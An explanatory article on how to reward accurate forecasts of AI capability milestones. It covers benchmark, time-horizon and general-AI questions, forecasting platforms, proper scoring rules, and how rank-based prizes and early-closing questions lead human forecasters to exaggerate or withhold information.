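# How to reward accurate forecasts of AI capability milestones

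## What is an AI milestone forecast, and what must an incentive achieve?

An AI milestone forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, stated precisely enough that someone can later check whether it was right. Regulators, companies and safety researchers want such forecasts because they have to plan before the technology arrives. Forecasters make them on public websites and in prize contests, betting markets and surveys, in return for cash, points, a place on a leaderboard or a trading profit. These rewards encourage different kinds of behaviour, not just accurate forecasting.

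A milestone question specifies a test, a threshold and a date. An invented example is "Will a public model score at least 80% on benchmark B by 31 December 2027?" A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Settlement, which most platforms call "resolution", is the official decision on the question's outcome, and it depends on the wording. Suppose a company has a model that scores 85% on benchmark B in November 2027 but first lets customers use it in January 2028. If "public" means that outsiders have access, the question settles as No, even though the capability existed before the deadline.

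### Three kinds of milestone question

Real questions about benchmark scores are much like the invented one. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a collection of bets on a site where people trade with points, includes a bet on a score of at least 80% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 the price was 98.9%, so traders thought this outcome almost certain. On other questions, forecasters predict the score itself. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the best accuracy any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

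A second kind of question concerns the length of task that a model can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long each of a set of software tasks would take a human expert and records which ones a model completes. It then fits a curve of success against task length, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "50% time horizon". In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast what the record would be at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

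The horizon is a statistical estimate, which complicates any bet on it. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has eighteen thresholds, from 6 hours to 50, and resolves according to the figure METR measures. By March, METR's estimate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. All eighteen thresholds lie inside that interval, so a trader is betting partly on capability and partly on where METR's central estimate falls. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving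 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

The broadest questions are about the year in which "general AI" arrives, and there nearly everything depends on the definition. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the estimate for the first general AI system was February 2033 in June 2026, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041. A companion question about "weakly general" AI stood at June 2028. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder question along with its criteria. One unified system must do all of the following:

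- pass a two-hour Turing test, by text, image and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable robot hardware and instructions a human could read
- average 90% on a broad question-and-answer test, with no subject below 75%
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

The question can be settled by a demonstration of all four, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he picks. The forecast of 2033 therefore combines a forecast about robots and model kits with a guess at what those three people would accept.

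### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is easy to achieve and can be useless. Suppose there are 100 questions like the one about benchmark B, each on a different benchmark, and 30 of them come out Yes. Ann knows this overall frequency, called the base rate, and answers 30% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show whether B is more or less likely than the other benchmarks to come out Yes.

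Ben gives 90% to 20 of the questions, and 18 of those come out Yes. He gives 15% to the other 80, and 12 of those come out Yes. He is as well calibrated as Ann, but his forecasts also separate the benchmarks that are about to be beaten from those that are not. They are sharper than hers, meaning that his probabilities are closer to 0 and 1. Sharp forecasts can still be badly calibrated. Carl gives 99% to 30 questions and 1% to the other 70, which makes him sharper than Ben, but only 18 of the 30 he rates at 99% come out Yes.

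For a forecast of a date or quantity, sharpness is measured by the width of the range. Cotra's middle 60% ran from 15 to 40 hours. Prices on Manifold's time-horizon market in February 2026 imply a similar spread, from roughly 14 to 35 hours, with a median just above 20. The Metaculus range for general AI covers more than twelve years. A wide range may honestly reflect the forecaster's uncertainty, and a good reward should not encourage people to narrow it just to appear precise.

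Judging all of this takes many questions, because Benchmark B settles only once, and a No doesn't show that a forecaster who said 70% was wrong. AI questions make this harder because they are not independent. One strong model released in December can turn a dozen benchmark questions to Yes in the same week, making a forecaster who was merely optimistic that year look highly skilled.

### Who runs the forecasts, and what participants get

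Metaculus belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. Visitors enter probabilities or ranges, stake nothing, and earn scores and rankings. In tournaments they can also win cash. Under the company's competition rules (Metaculus, 2025), entry is free, prizes depend on rank and performance, and its settlement decisions are final. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that human entrants in the seasonal Metaculus Cup shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, and that an AI won the Cup for the first time in September 2026. Developers of forecasting bots compete for a separate $175,000 a year (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus also hosts a yearly contest with the blog Astral Codex Ten. The 2027 edition has $10,000 for the best forecasters and is open to AI agents, according to the blog's *Suggest Questions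 For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*.

Good Judgment Open is the free public site of Good Judgment, a company that grew out of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the 2010s. Participants get accuracy scores and a track record that can lead to paid work. In *About*, deneufville recounts finishing among the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament, qualifying in 2014 as a "superforecaster" (a label for the most accurate forecasters in such contests), and then forecasting professionally for Good Judgment and others.

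Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 50 cents can be read as a probability of 50%. Someone who believes the true chance is 67% expects to gain 17 cents on each contract bought at that price. Manifold uses play money called mana. From September 2024 to March 2025 it also tried a currency that users could cash out, according to the encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*. In November 2026 new users still received 1,000 mana free. Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* also links to real-money trading on MNX, an outside exchange.

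Participants on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money and win it from each other. Most of this trading has little to do with AI, and about 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting (Asterisk, 2026). The legal position of both companies was unsettled in late 2026. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission was investigating both while defending in court its own authority over such markets, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's CFTC Probes Kalshi and Polymarket While Defending Prediction Markets*. On 23 November, Jarvis (2026) reported in *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* that the agency had sent its final rule to the White House. A day later, Gouker (2026) reported in *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?* that Kalshi had won a reprieve in New York and was pausing in Utah.

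Surveys collect forecasts without any trading. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. In the spring 2026 wave, panelists forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the medians for experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours. AI Digest's yearly survey is open to anyone. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the 2025 round, counted 421 forecasters, most of whom came through AI Digest's X posts and newsletter. Every question in the 2026 round was optional, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* offered a place on a public leaderboard as the reward.

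### The four jobs of an incentive

To produce a usable probability for benchmark B, a reward must attract forecasters, motivate them to put in effort, get them to report what they believe, and show whose forecasts deserve weight. A scheme can attract many forecasters and still fail at the other three.

Attracting forecasters can be cheap. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus contest had 2,975 participants, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, the top finishers won approximately $100 each, plus some publicity. But people choose the questions that interest them. In June 2026, about 1,900 forecasters had given Metaculus a date for general AI, a question that may take decades to settle. Only 109 had forecast the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, for the end of that August, a question with ten weeks left to run. Some of the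 gap exists because the general AI question has been open for years.

Getting forecasters to make an effort is harder, because nobody can see effort directly. AI Digest's 2025 survey included RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which the highest possible average was about 1.82, as anyone could work out from the question's background notes. Some participants forecast higher scores. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to people who never considered the ceiling, as one would expect when forecasters lose nothing by answering carelessly. An organiser can pay for visible work instead. In a policy forecasting challenge that the research organisation RAND ran with Metaculus, the best forecaster received $927, while the student who wrote the most useful comments received $1,600.

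A forecaster can research a question carefully and still have a reason to misreport their conclusion. Suppose a forecaster has studied benchmark B for a week and believes the chance is 60%. If the only prize goes to first place among a thousand entrants, 60% is a poor entry because many others will say something similar, while 95% at least gives a chance of standing out. Prizes based on rank can create this temptation even when the scoring formula rewards honesty. An earlier AI tournament on Metaculus used scores under which people should expect to do best by stating their true beliefs, but then divided $43,500 according to rank.

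Finally, someone who reads 400 forecasts for benchmark B has to decide which of them to trust. A market weights forecasts by money, so the trader who stakes the most moves the price the most, whether out of knowledge or enthusiasm. Panels and tournaments can track the accuracy of each forecaster by name, and the Forecasting Research Institute wants to identify the most accurate panelists so that it can see what they believe about other topics. One good year is weak evidence that a forecaster will stay accurate. Cotra came third of 421 in AI Digest's 2025 survey, but seven weeks after making her forecasts for 2026 she wrote that those on software engineering already looked much too conservative. There is a stronger case for trusting Peter Wildeford, who came 14th in the AI Digest survey, because he has won the Astral Codex Ten contest and regularly finishes in the top 20 or so.

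## Which payment rules make an honest forecast the best one to give?

Suppose a forecaster privately puts the chance of Yes on the benchmark B question at 70%. The most obvious payment rule is a dollar for every percentage point placed on the correct answer. A forecast of 70% then earns $70 on Yes and $30 on No, an average of $58. A forecast of 90% would average $66, and a forecast of 100% would average $70, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. Metaculus gives a similar example with a die in its *Scores FAQ*. Under this linear rule, someone who knows that a six has a one-in-six chance scores 0.72 on average by forecasting that chance and 0.80 by forecasting 5%.

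A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The linear rule is not proper, but squaring the error makes it proper.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. Call the forecaster's belief p and the report r. The loss is (1 − r)² with probability p, and r² with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is

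p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Multiplying out both sides confirms that they are equal. The forecaster can't affect p(1 − p), which depends only on the belief. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. An honest report is therefore the best one to give, whatever the belief is.

The logarithmic (log) score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is always zero or negative, and higher is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which rises as r approaches p from below and falls once r passes p. The table compares the rules for a forecaster who believes 70%.

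| Report | Average linear payment | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $58 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | $66 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | $70 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

Good Judgment Open adds the squared gaps for Yes and No, so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. In an example from GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a 70% forecast that comes true scores 0.18. Doubling every score doesn't change which report is best.

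The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme forecasts. If someone raises a forecast from 99% to 99.9% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score worsens only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log score drops from −4.6 to −6.9. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants good forecasts of unlikely events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

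Sharper forecasts improve both scores only if they are calibrated well enough. On the 100 benchmark questions, Ann, who always says 30%, has an average Brier score of 0.21. Ben, who is just as well calibrated but sharper, gets 0.12. Carl, who is the sharpest but badly calibrated, gets 0.24, which is worse than Ann's score. The log score ranks them in the same order but penalizes Carl more heavily, with −1.11 for Carl, −0.61 for Ann and −0.40 for Ben.

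These results assume that forecasters care only about their average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, consider an analyst who believes an event is 75% likely and is paid 100 × (1 − Brier score). An honest report pays 93.75 or 43.75, which averages 81.25, but a sufficiently cautious analyst would report 50%, which pays 75 for certain. A less cautious analyst, who values money by its square root, would report about 69%. An organiser can avoid the problem by paying in lottery tickets for one fixed prize, because each ticket adds the same chance of winning. Few people would be cautious enough for this to matter at stakes of a few dollars, but it matters more at large stakes, which may be needed to get people to do research.

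### What a better forecast earns

The proof for the Brier score also shows that small improvements earn little. A report that differs from the best available belief by d adds d² to the expected loss. Suppose the organiser pays $100 for each full point of Brier score. A forecaster who would have reported 65% spends an hour on research, concludes that the right figure is 70%, and reports that instead. The expected gain is 0.05² × $100, or 25 cents. If the forecaster values the hour at $50, the organiser must raise the rate to $20,000 a point to make the research worthwhile.

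Larger corrections pay far better. Moving from 50% to 70% is worth $4 at the original rate, sixteen times as much as a move a quarter of that size. Research money is therefore best spent on questions where the first guess is likely to be badly wrong. Ben's advantage over Ann is worth $9 a question, which pays for about eleven minutes of work at $50 an hour.

Forecasters can also earn most of the money without doing any work. A payment of $100 × (1 − Brier score) gives $75 to anyone who enters 50% without reading the question, and an average of $79 to someone who has good reason to say 70%. The organiser could deduct $75 from everybody, but few volunteers would sign up if an honest 70% forecast left them owing $24 whenever the question settled as No.

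Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, analyse how much research a given reward will buy. In one example, a forecaster must predict tomorrow's toss of a biased coin and can pay to toss it today as often as they like. After n tosses, the squared error of the estimate is roughly proportional to 1/n, so one more toss reduces it by about 1/n². The forecaster stops when that reduction, multiplied by the stakes, is less than the price of a toss. The number of tosses therefore grows with the square root of the stakes, but the error itself shrinks only with their fourth root, so the organiser must offer sixteen times as much to halve it.

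Switching to another standard rule helps much less. When Neyman and colleagues scaled the rules to the same average payout, the error was about 3% higher with the log score than with the best possible rule, and about 10% higher with the Brier score. The mathematical result is exact only when tosses are very cheap, but their simulations with more expensive tosses gave similar results.

Research on an AI milestone is often a single task, such as reading a benchmark's documentation, that the forecaster either does or doesn't do. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) found that when payments have a fixed maximum, the rule that gives the forecaster the strongest reason to do the work is a bet on whether the true value is above or below the starting estimate.

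Suppose everyone starts at 65% on benchmark B, and research will move a careful reader to 60% or 70% with equal probability. If payments are capped at $100, the rule that best rewards this research pays about $54 on Yes to anyone who forecast above 65%, and $100 on No to anyone who forecast below it. Without research, a person expects $35 from either forecast. With it, they expect $38.85. Research therefore raises the expected payment by $3.85, compared with 25 cents under the Brier score.

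The drawback is that forecasts of 66% and 99% earn the same payment, so the organiser learns the direction of the forecaster's opinion but not its strength. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes the forecaster's exact belief the best answer again, but a careless figure then costs the forecaster almost nothing. The organiser must also know the starting estimate. Li and colleagues show that when the organiser doesn't know it, a quadratic rule like the Brier score stays within a constant factor of the best available rule. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) adds that the quadratic and log scores are each the best choice under different assumptions about what the forecaster could learn. An organiser with a small budget has reason to keep the Brier or log score and spend the money on fewer questions.

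### Forecasts of a score or a date

An organiser can learn more by asking for a distribution of possible top scores on benchmark B. Suppose a forecaster thinks the best public model at the end of 2027 is equally likely to score anywhere from 74% to 94%. This implies a 70% chance of reaching 80%, and it also gives a chance for every other threshold.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, makes use of all those thresholds. It treats "Will the score be at most x?" as a separate question for each x, computes the Brier score of each, and adds them up:

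CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the score is at most x, y is the actual result, and 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. The CRPS is proper because it is a sum of Brier scores, which are proper. If the forecaster gives a single number instead of a range, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result.

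The log score also works for quantities. It is the logarithm of the forecast's density at the actual result, which measures how concentrated the forecaster's probability was around that value. Narrowing the range raises the density inside it and lowers the density outside. Metaculus adds a small uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, so the penalty for a complete miss is large but finite. The table shows what the forecaster who believes in the range from 74% to 94% can expect from three different reports. The Metaculus column uses the site's Baseline score for quantities, a rescaled log score on which a flat forecast from 0% to 100% earns zero.

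| Reported range | Expected CRPS (lower is better) | Expected Metaculus score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 74% to 94% (honest) | 3.3 | about +80 |
| 82% to 86% (too narrow) | 4.4 | about −150 |
| 68% to 100% (too wide) | 3.7 | about +57 |

Under both rules, forecasters should expect a worse score if they report a range narrower or wider than the one they believe. If research narrows a forecaster's belief to a ten-point range and they report it honestly, the expected CRPS falls to 1.7 (lower is better) and the expected Metaculus score rises to about +115.

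The rules treat near misses differently. A forecast of 82% to 86% gets a CRPS penalty of 2.3 if the result is 87%, and 43 if it is 40%. Metaculus would give about −230 in both cases. Like CRPS, Good Judgment Open gives credit for near misses, using a special scoring rule for questions whose answers are ordered ranges of dates or quantities.

Units matter for the CRPS as well. If a forecaster gives a single figure of 24 hours for METR's time horizon, the error is 16 hours when the result is 40 hours and 9 hours when it is 15. In doublings, the two errors are almost equal, at 0.74 and 0.68. Scoring in hours therefore penalises forecasters more for underestimating progress than for overestimating it by the same factor. With the log score, changing the units shifts everybody's score by the same amount, so the differences between forecasters don't change.

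When a question asks for a date, the event may come after the last date on the scale or never happen. Metaculus then scores only the total probability the forecaster placed after that date, as if the question had been "Will it happen after this date?"

### Questions that close early

Forecasters update as news arrives, so platforms usually average their scores over the time a question is open. This can make a proper score improper if how long the question stays open depends on the answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this flaw at Good Judgment Open. The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores up to the day the question closed, and a question about an event "by" some date closed as soon as the event occurred. Benchmark B has this form, since it can settle as Yes on any day but as No only at the deadline.

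One of their examples is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose the benchmark B question opens at the start of 2027, and only one developer has a serious chance of reaching 80%. It will release its model at the end of June, and a forecaster gives the model a 60% chance of success. If the model succeeds, the question closes then. If it fails, the question stays open until December, and the forecaster can safely and correctly forecast 0% for the second half of the year.

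Call the forecast for the first half r. On Yes, the average covers only the first half, and the loss is (1 − r)². On No, the loss from the first half is diluted by six perfect months, which leaves r²/2. The expected score is

0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4 × r²/2

A forecaster who honestly reports 60% has an expected score of 0.168, where lower is better, but reporting 75% brings it down to 0.150, the lowest possible value. Exaggerating helps because the site gives the months before an early Yes more weight than it would give the same months if the answer were No.

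The distortion gets worse as the first period gets shorter. If that period takes up a share w of the planned time, the best report is p / (p + (1 − p)w). In another of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year, so the best opening forecast is 74%. They also claim that a forecaster who sees a 1% chance on the first day of a two-year question should enter 99.86%, but this appears to be a slip, because their formula gives 88%.

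Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. When Good Judgment Open asked whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, the crowd's forecasts started much too high, as expected from the flaw. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone was exploiting the rule deliberately. Forecasters may learn from their scores, and those who exaggerate early may rise in the rankings. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of the site, so the flaw could affect who earns that title, although Sempere and Lawsen guess that it has little effect on the research behind superforecasting.

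An organiser can solve this by setting the weight of each day in advance. In the benchmark B example, the first half of the year should count for half of the score whether or not the question closes in June. The honest forecast then scores 0.120 and the exaggerated one 0.131, so the honest forecast again does better. An organiser can also word the question so that it doesn't close early. Good Judgment Open normally keeps a question open until its end date if it asks about the situation "as of" that date, so "What will the top score be as of 31 December?" would normally stay open until then.

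Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised it with IARPA during the original tournament, but the other participants voted against a correction. The private platform that its superforecasters use has a proper rule, but the public site doesn't appear to have changed. The public site's FAQ, last updated in August 2023 and still posted in December 2025, describes the same daily averages, multiplied by the share of possible days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. It doesn't mention an adjustment for early closing.

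Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) addressed the issue much earlier by introducing scores averaged over time and changing the treatment of questions that settle early. Today the site gives everyone a score of zero for the days between an early settlement and the planned closing date, and includes those zeros in the average. In Metaculus' example, an employee has a 24% chance of being fired this year, most of it from a performance review this week. Without the zeros, an honest forecast has an expected score of +36, and opening with a false 99% would raise it to +68. With the zeros, the false opening would lower the expected score from +56 to +48.

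This is a drawback for AI questions because people who foresee an unusually fast advance get little credit for it. If a model clears benchmark B one month into a twelve-month question, even a perfect forecaster receives only a twelfth of the normal points. Many people find this confusing, and the FAQ has an entry headed "Why did I get a small score when I was right?"

### Metaculus's Baseline and Peer scores

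Metaculus adopted its two main scores in late 2023, and both are versions of the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance. For a Yes-or-No question it is

Baseline = 100 × (log₂(probability given to the actual outcome) + 1)

A forecast of 50% always earns zero, and a perfect forecast would earn 100. Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so scores actually range from −897 to +99.9. Someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect to gain about 12 points on average by forecasting 70%, but to lose about 10 by forecasting 90%. This rule rewards effort as little as the Brier score does, because correcting a forecast from 65% to 70% adds an average of only 0.8 points.

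The Peer score compares a forecast with the others on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of the other forecasters' log scores. All the Peer scores on a question therefore add up to zero. The score is still proper, because nobody can change the forecasts that others have made. Suppose only three people forecast benchmark B:

| Forecast | Baseline if Yes | Peer if Yes | Baseline if No | Peer if No |
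|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +85 | +42 | −232 | −135 |
| 70% | +49 | +4 | −74 | +29 |
| 50% | 0 | −46 | 0 | +106 |

The 50% forecaster gets no Baseline points in either case but earns 106 Peer points if the question settles as No, for staying cautious when the others were too confident. On an easy question, by contrast, a forecaster who gives 99% to an almost certain milestone earns 99 Baseline points when it happens, but close to zero Peer points if everyone else gave much the same answer.

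The leaderboards widen this gap. Metaculus ranks people on one board by the sum of their Baseline scores, which suits those who forecast on many questions and keep their forecasts up to date. Another board ranks them by the average of their Peer scores, which suits those who research a few questions deeply.

Forecasters can earn points on either measure by copying Metaculus's Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It is usually more accurate than most of the forecasters who contribute to it, so anyone who repeats it can expect a decent score while adding no information. Many tournament questions therefore hide the Community Prediction at first, and Metaculus can also calculate a "spot" score, which by default counts only the forecast standing when the Community Prediction is revealed.

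## Why do prizes for the top places distort forecasts?

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. But most contests use the scores to award something else, such as a cash prize for first place or the title of superforecaster. To win these, a forecaster has to beat other people, and giving the most accurate forecast is often a poor way to do that.

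### One question and one prize

Suppose ten people enter a contest with one question, benchmark B, and one prize for the best Brier score. All ten believe the chance of Yes is 60%. If they all report 60%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of the prize. If one reports 61% instead, she wins alone whenever the answer is Yes, so her chance of the prize rises to 60%. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

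The others then have reason to respond. One reports 62% and would now win if the outcome is Yes, while another reports 59% and would win alone if it is No. The reports keep moving outwards until six people say 100% and four say 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning, the same as when they were all honest, and nobody can gain by moving. Someone who switched from 100% to 0% would share the prize on No with four others, for a chance of 8%, and someone who went back to 60% would never win. So ten people who agree with each other end up giving the most extreme forecasts possible, without improving their chances.

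The best forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability of an event is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob reports 90% and Charlie reports 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) studies a milder version in which two forecasters care both about their score and about beating each other. A competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, which makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. A reader who knows how much they exaggerate can adjust for it, but only if different beliefs still lead to different reports. In the ten-person contest, someone who believes 60% and someone who believes 95%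 could both report 100%.

Such a contest is a bad way to find out which individuals to trust, but it may distort the crowd's average less than the individual forecasts. If ten people all believe 60%, and six report 100% while four report 0%, their average is still 60%. Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in 2013 that, in one model, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues reply in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that better methods of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averages and can take advantage of honest reports.

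Andrew Landgraf played this way when he won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, in which entrants forecast US college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". Witkowski and colleagues point out that contestants who spend time predicting their rivals have less time to predict the event.

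### How many questions are enough?

The more questions a contest has, the less luck on any one of them matters. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest in which a forecaster who knew the exact odds faced 30 rivals. With five questions, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% by luck alone. Misstating the forecast on one question raised the figure to 16.2%, and misstating it on two raised it to 17.3%. By about ten questions, the forecaster gained much less from misstating one forecast.

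Metaculus has relied on the same effect. It planned to include enough questions, probably more than 20, to make the chance of winning through extreme forecasts vanishingly small. It also shares some prize pools among many accurate forecasters, as in the Metaculus Cup, which reduces the extra reward for coming first. Metaculus was wary of paying everyone strictly by accuracy, because that could legally count as betting.

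Even in a long contest, a forecaster can sometimes improve her chance of winning by misreporting her beliefs. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one forecaster knows whether the true chance on each question is 90% or 10%, while her rivals know nothing and report 50%. With 32 or more questions, she is more likely to win if she reports 70% and 30% than if she stays close to the truth. She is far ahead, so she gives up some expected score to protect her lead. This example contradicts the common belief that long contests reward honesty. It also contradicts *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021), which analysed tournaments of around 100 questions and concluded that honesty is best in the long run.

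The reward for this caution can be very small. In a contest with 32 questions, a forecaster who honestly reports 90% or 10% on each one would lose to the 50% crowd only if at least ten outcomes went against her, which happens about once in 1,200 contests. The opposite temptation, to take risks, matters more in practice, because a forecaster who is behind needs a large swing to catch up and has little to lose. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers limit what leaderboards reveal during a contest, so that fewer people know they are far ahead or far behind.

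More encouragingly, they also proved that two closely matched forecasters will report roughly what they believe, if both have a real chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts. The proof limits how far their reports will stray from their beliefs. That limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes sixteen times as many questions. Monroe and colleagues doubt that this result extends to a large field. When there are many good forecasters, each has to beat the luckiest of the others, which again favours exaggeration. Besides Landgraf, they cite Astral Codex Ten's contest on the events of 2022 as a case in which winners exaggerated.

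### Twenty AI questions can act like five

The mathematical results on long contests assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI milestones aren't. Witkowski and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every question is a copy of the first. The organiser then learns nothing more about who is best from the extra questions, whatever the rules of the contest.

An invented contest gives a rough idea of how much this matters, using figures inferred from a simple model. The contest has 20 benchmark questions, each with a 50% chance of Yes. Dana knows this. Each of her 100 rivals honestly believes the chance is either 40% or 60% on each question, and these errors are random. If Dana reports 50% throughout, she has the best expected Brier score in the field, but some rival will almost certainly be luckier and beat her to first place. She could instead report 70% on every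 question, which amounts to a bet that AI will progress quickly.

Half of all years are fast and half are slow. The pace has no effect in the first row of the table, so the questions there are independent. Its effect grows with each row. The second column gives the number of independent questions whose overall share of Yes answers would be as hard to predict as the share in that row. In the last column, the organiser divides a pool among the people who score above the average, in proportion to how far above it they are.

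| Chance of Yes in a fast year / slow year | Equivalent number of independent questions | Dana's chance of a single first prize if she reports 70% | Her expected share of a shared pool if she reports 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 20 | 3% | 0.7% |
| 60% / 40% | 11 | 8% | 1.3% |
| 70% / 30% | 5 | 23% | 2.8% |
| 80% / 20% | 3 | 41% | 4.6% |

If Dana forecasts honestly, she can expect 1.1% of the shared pool in every row. Exaggerating lowers her expected winnings when the questions are independent, which supports Metaculus's approach of combining many questions with shared prizes. But in the third row, the same exaggeration more than doubles her expected share. She is still tempted to exaggerate when the pool is shared because she loses no more money in a bad year than in a mediocre one.

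The model overstates how well the gamble would work in a real contest. Some rivals would also forecast a fast year, either because they expected one or because they were gambling too. If nine other people copied Dana in the last row, each of the ten would have about a 4% chance of winning the single prize, which is still far better than her chance if she is honest. The organiser could make the gamble less attractive by choosing questions that don't depend much on the overall pace of AI progress, such as which of two developers will have the higher score. A contest that covers several years would also help, provided that some of them are fast and others slow.

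### What contestants keep to themselves

Ranking people against each other also discourages them from sharing what they know. If Dana learns that a developer is about to release a much stronger model, saying so in a comment would improve her rivals' forecasts and reduce her lead. Sempere and Lawsen report that the first round of a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress attracted few forecasts, and the organisers then required each participant to write at least three comments. One of the site's top ten forecasters said he had been commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that "it's better for me not to share". Sempere and Lawsen found that half of the top ten had commented on fewer than 10% of the questions they forecast, although one had commented on 60%. Low rates could also reflect a lack of time.

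A contestant could go further and post something misleading. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider this urgent for forecasting sites, which were still small, but they cited a precedent from a real-money market. In 2017, an unknown group published a dubious poll in which the musician Kid Rock led a sitting US senator. On PredictIt, a political betting site, the price of a bet on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A fabricated leak about a benchmark result could shift AI forecasts in a similar way.

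Publishing each person's forecast makes deception harder. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, made this point in reply to an earlier version of the argument that Sempere helped to write. If someone argues for 20% in a comment while forecasting 80%, other people can see the mismatch. They still can't check the reasoning, though, because the forecast doesn't show the evidence behind it.

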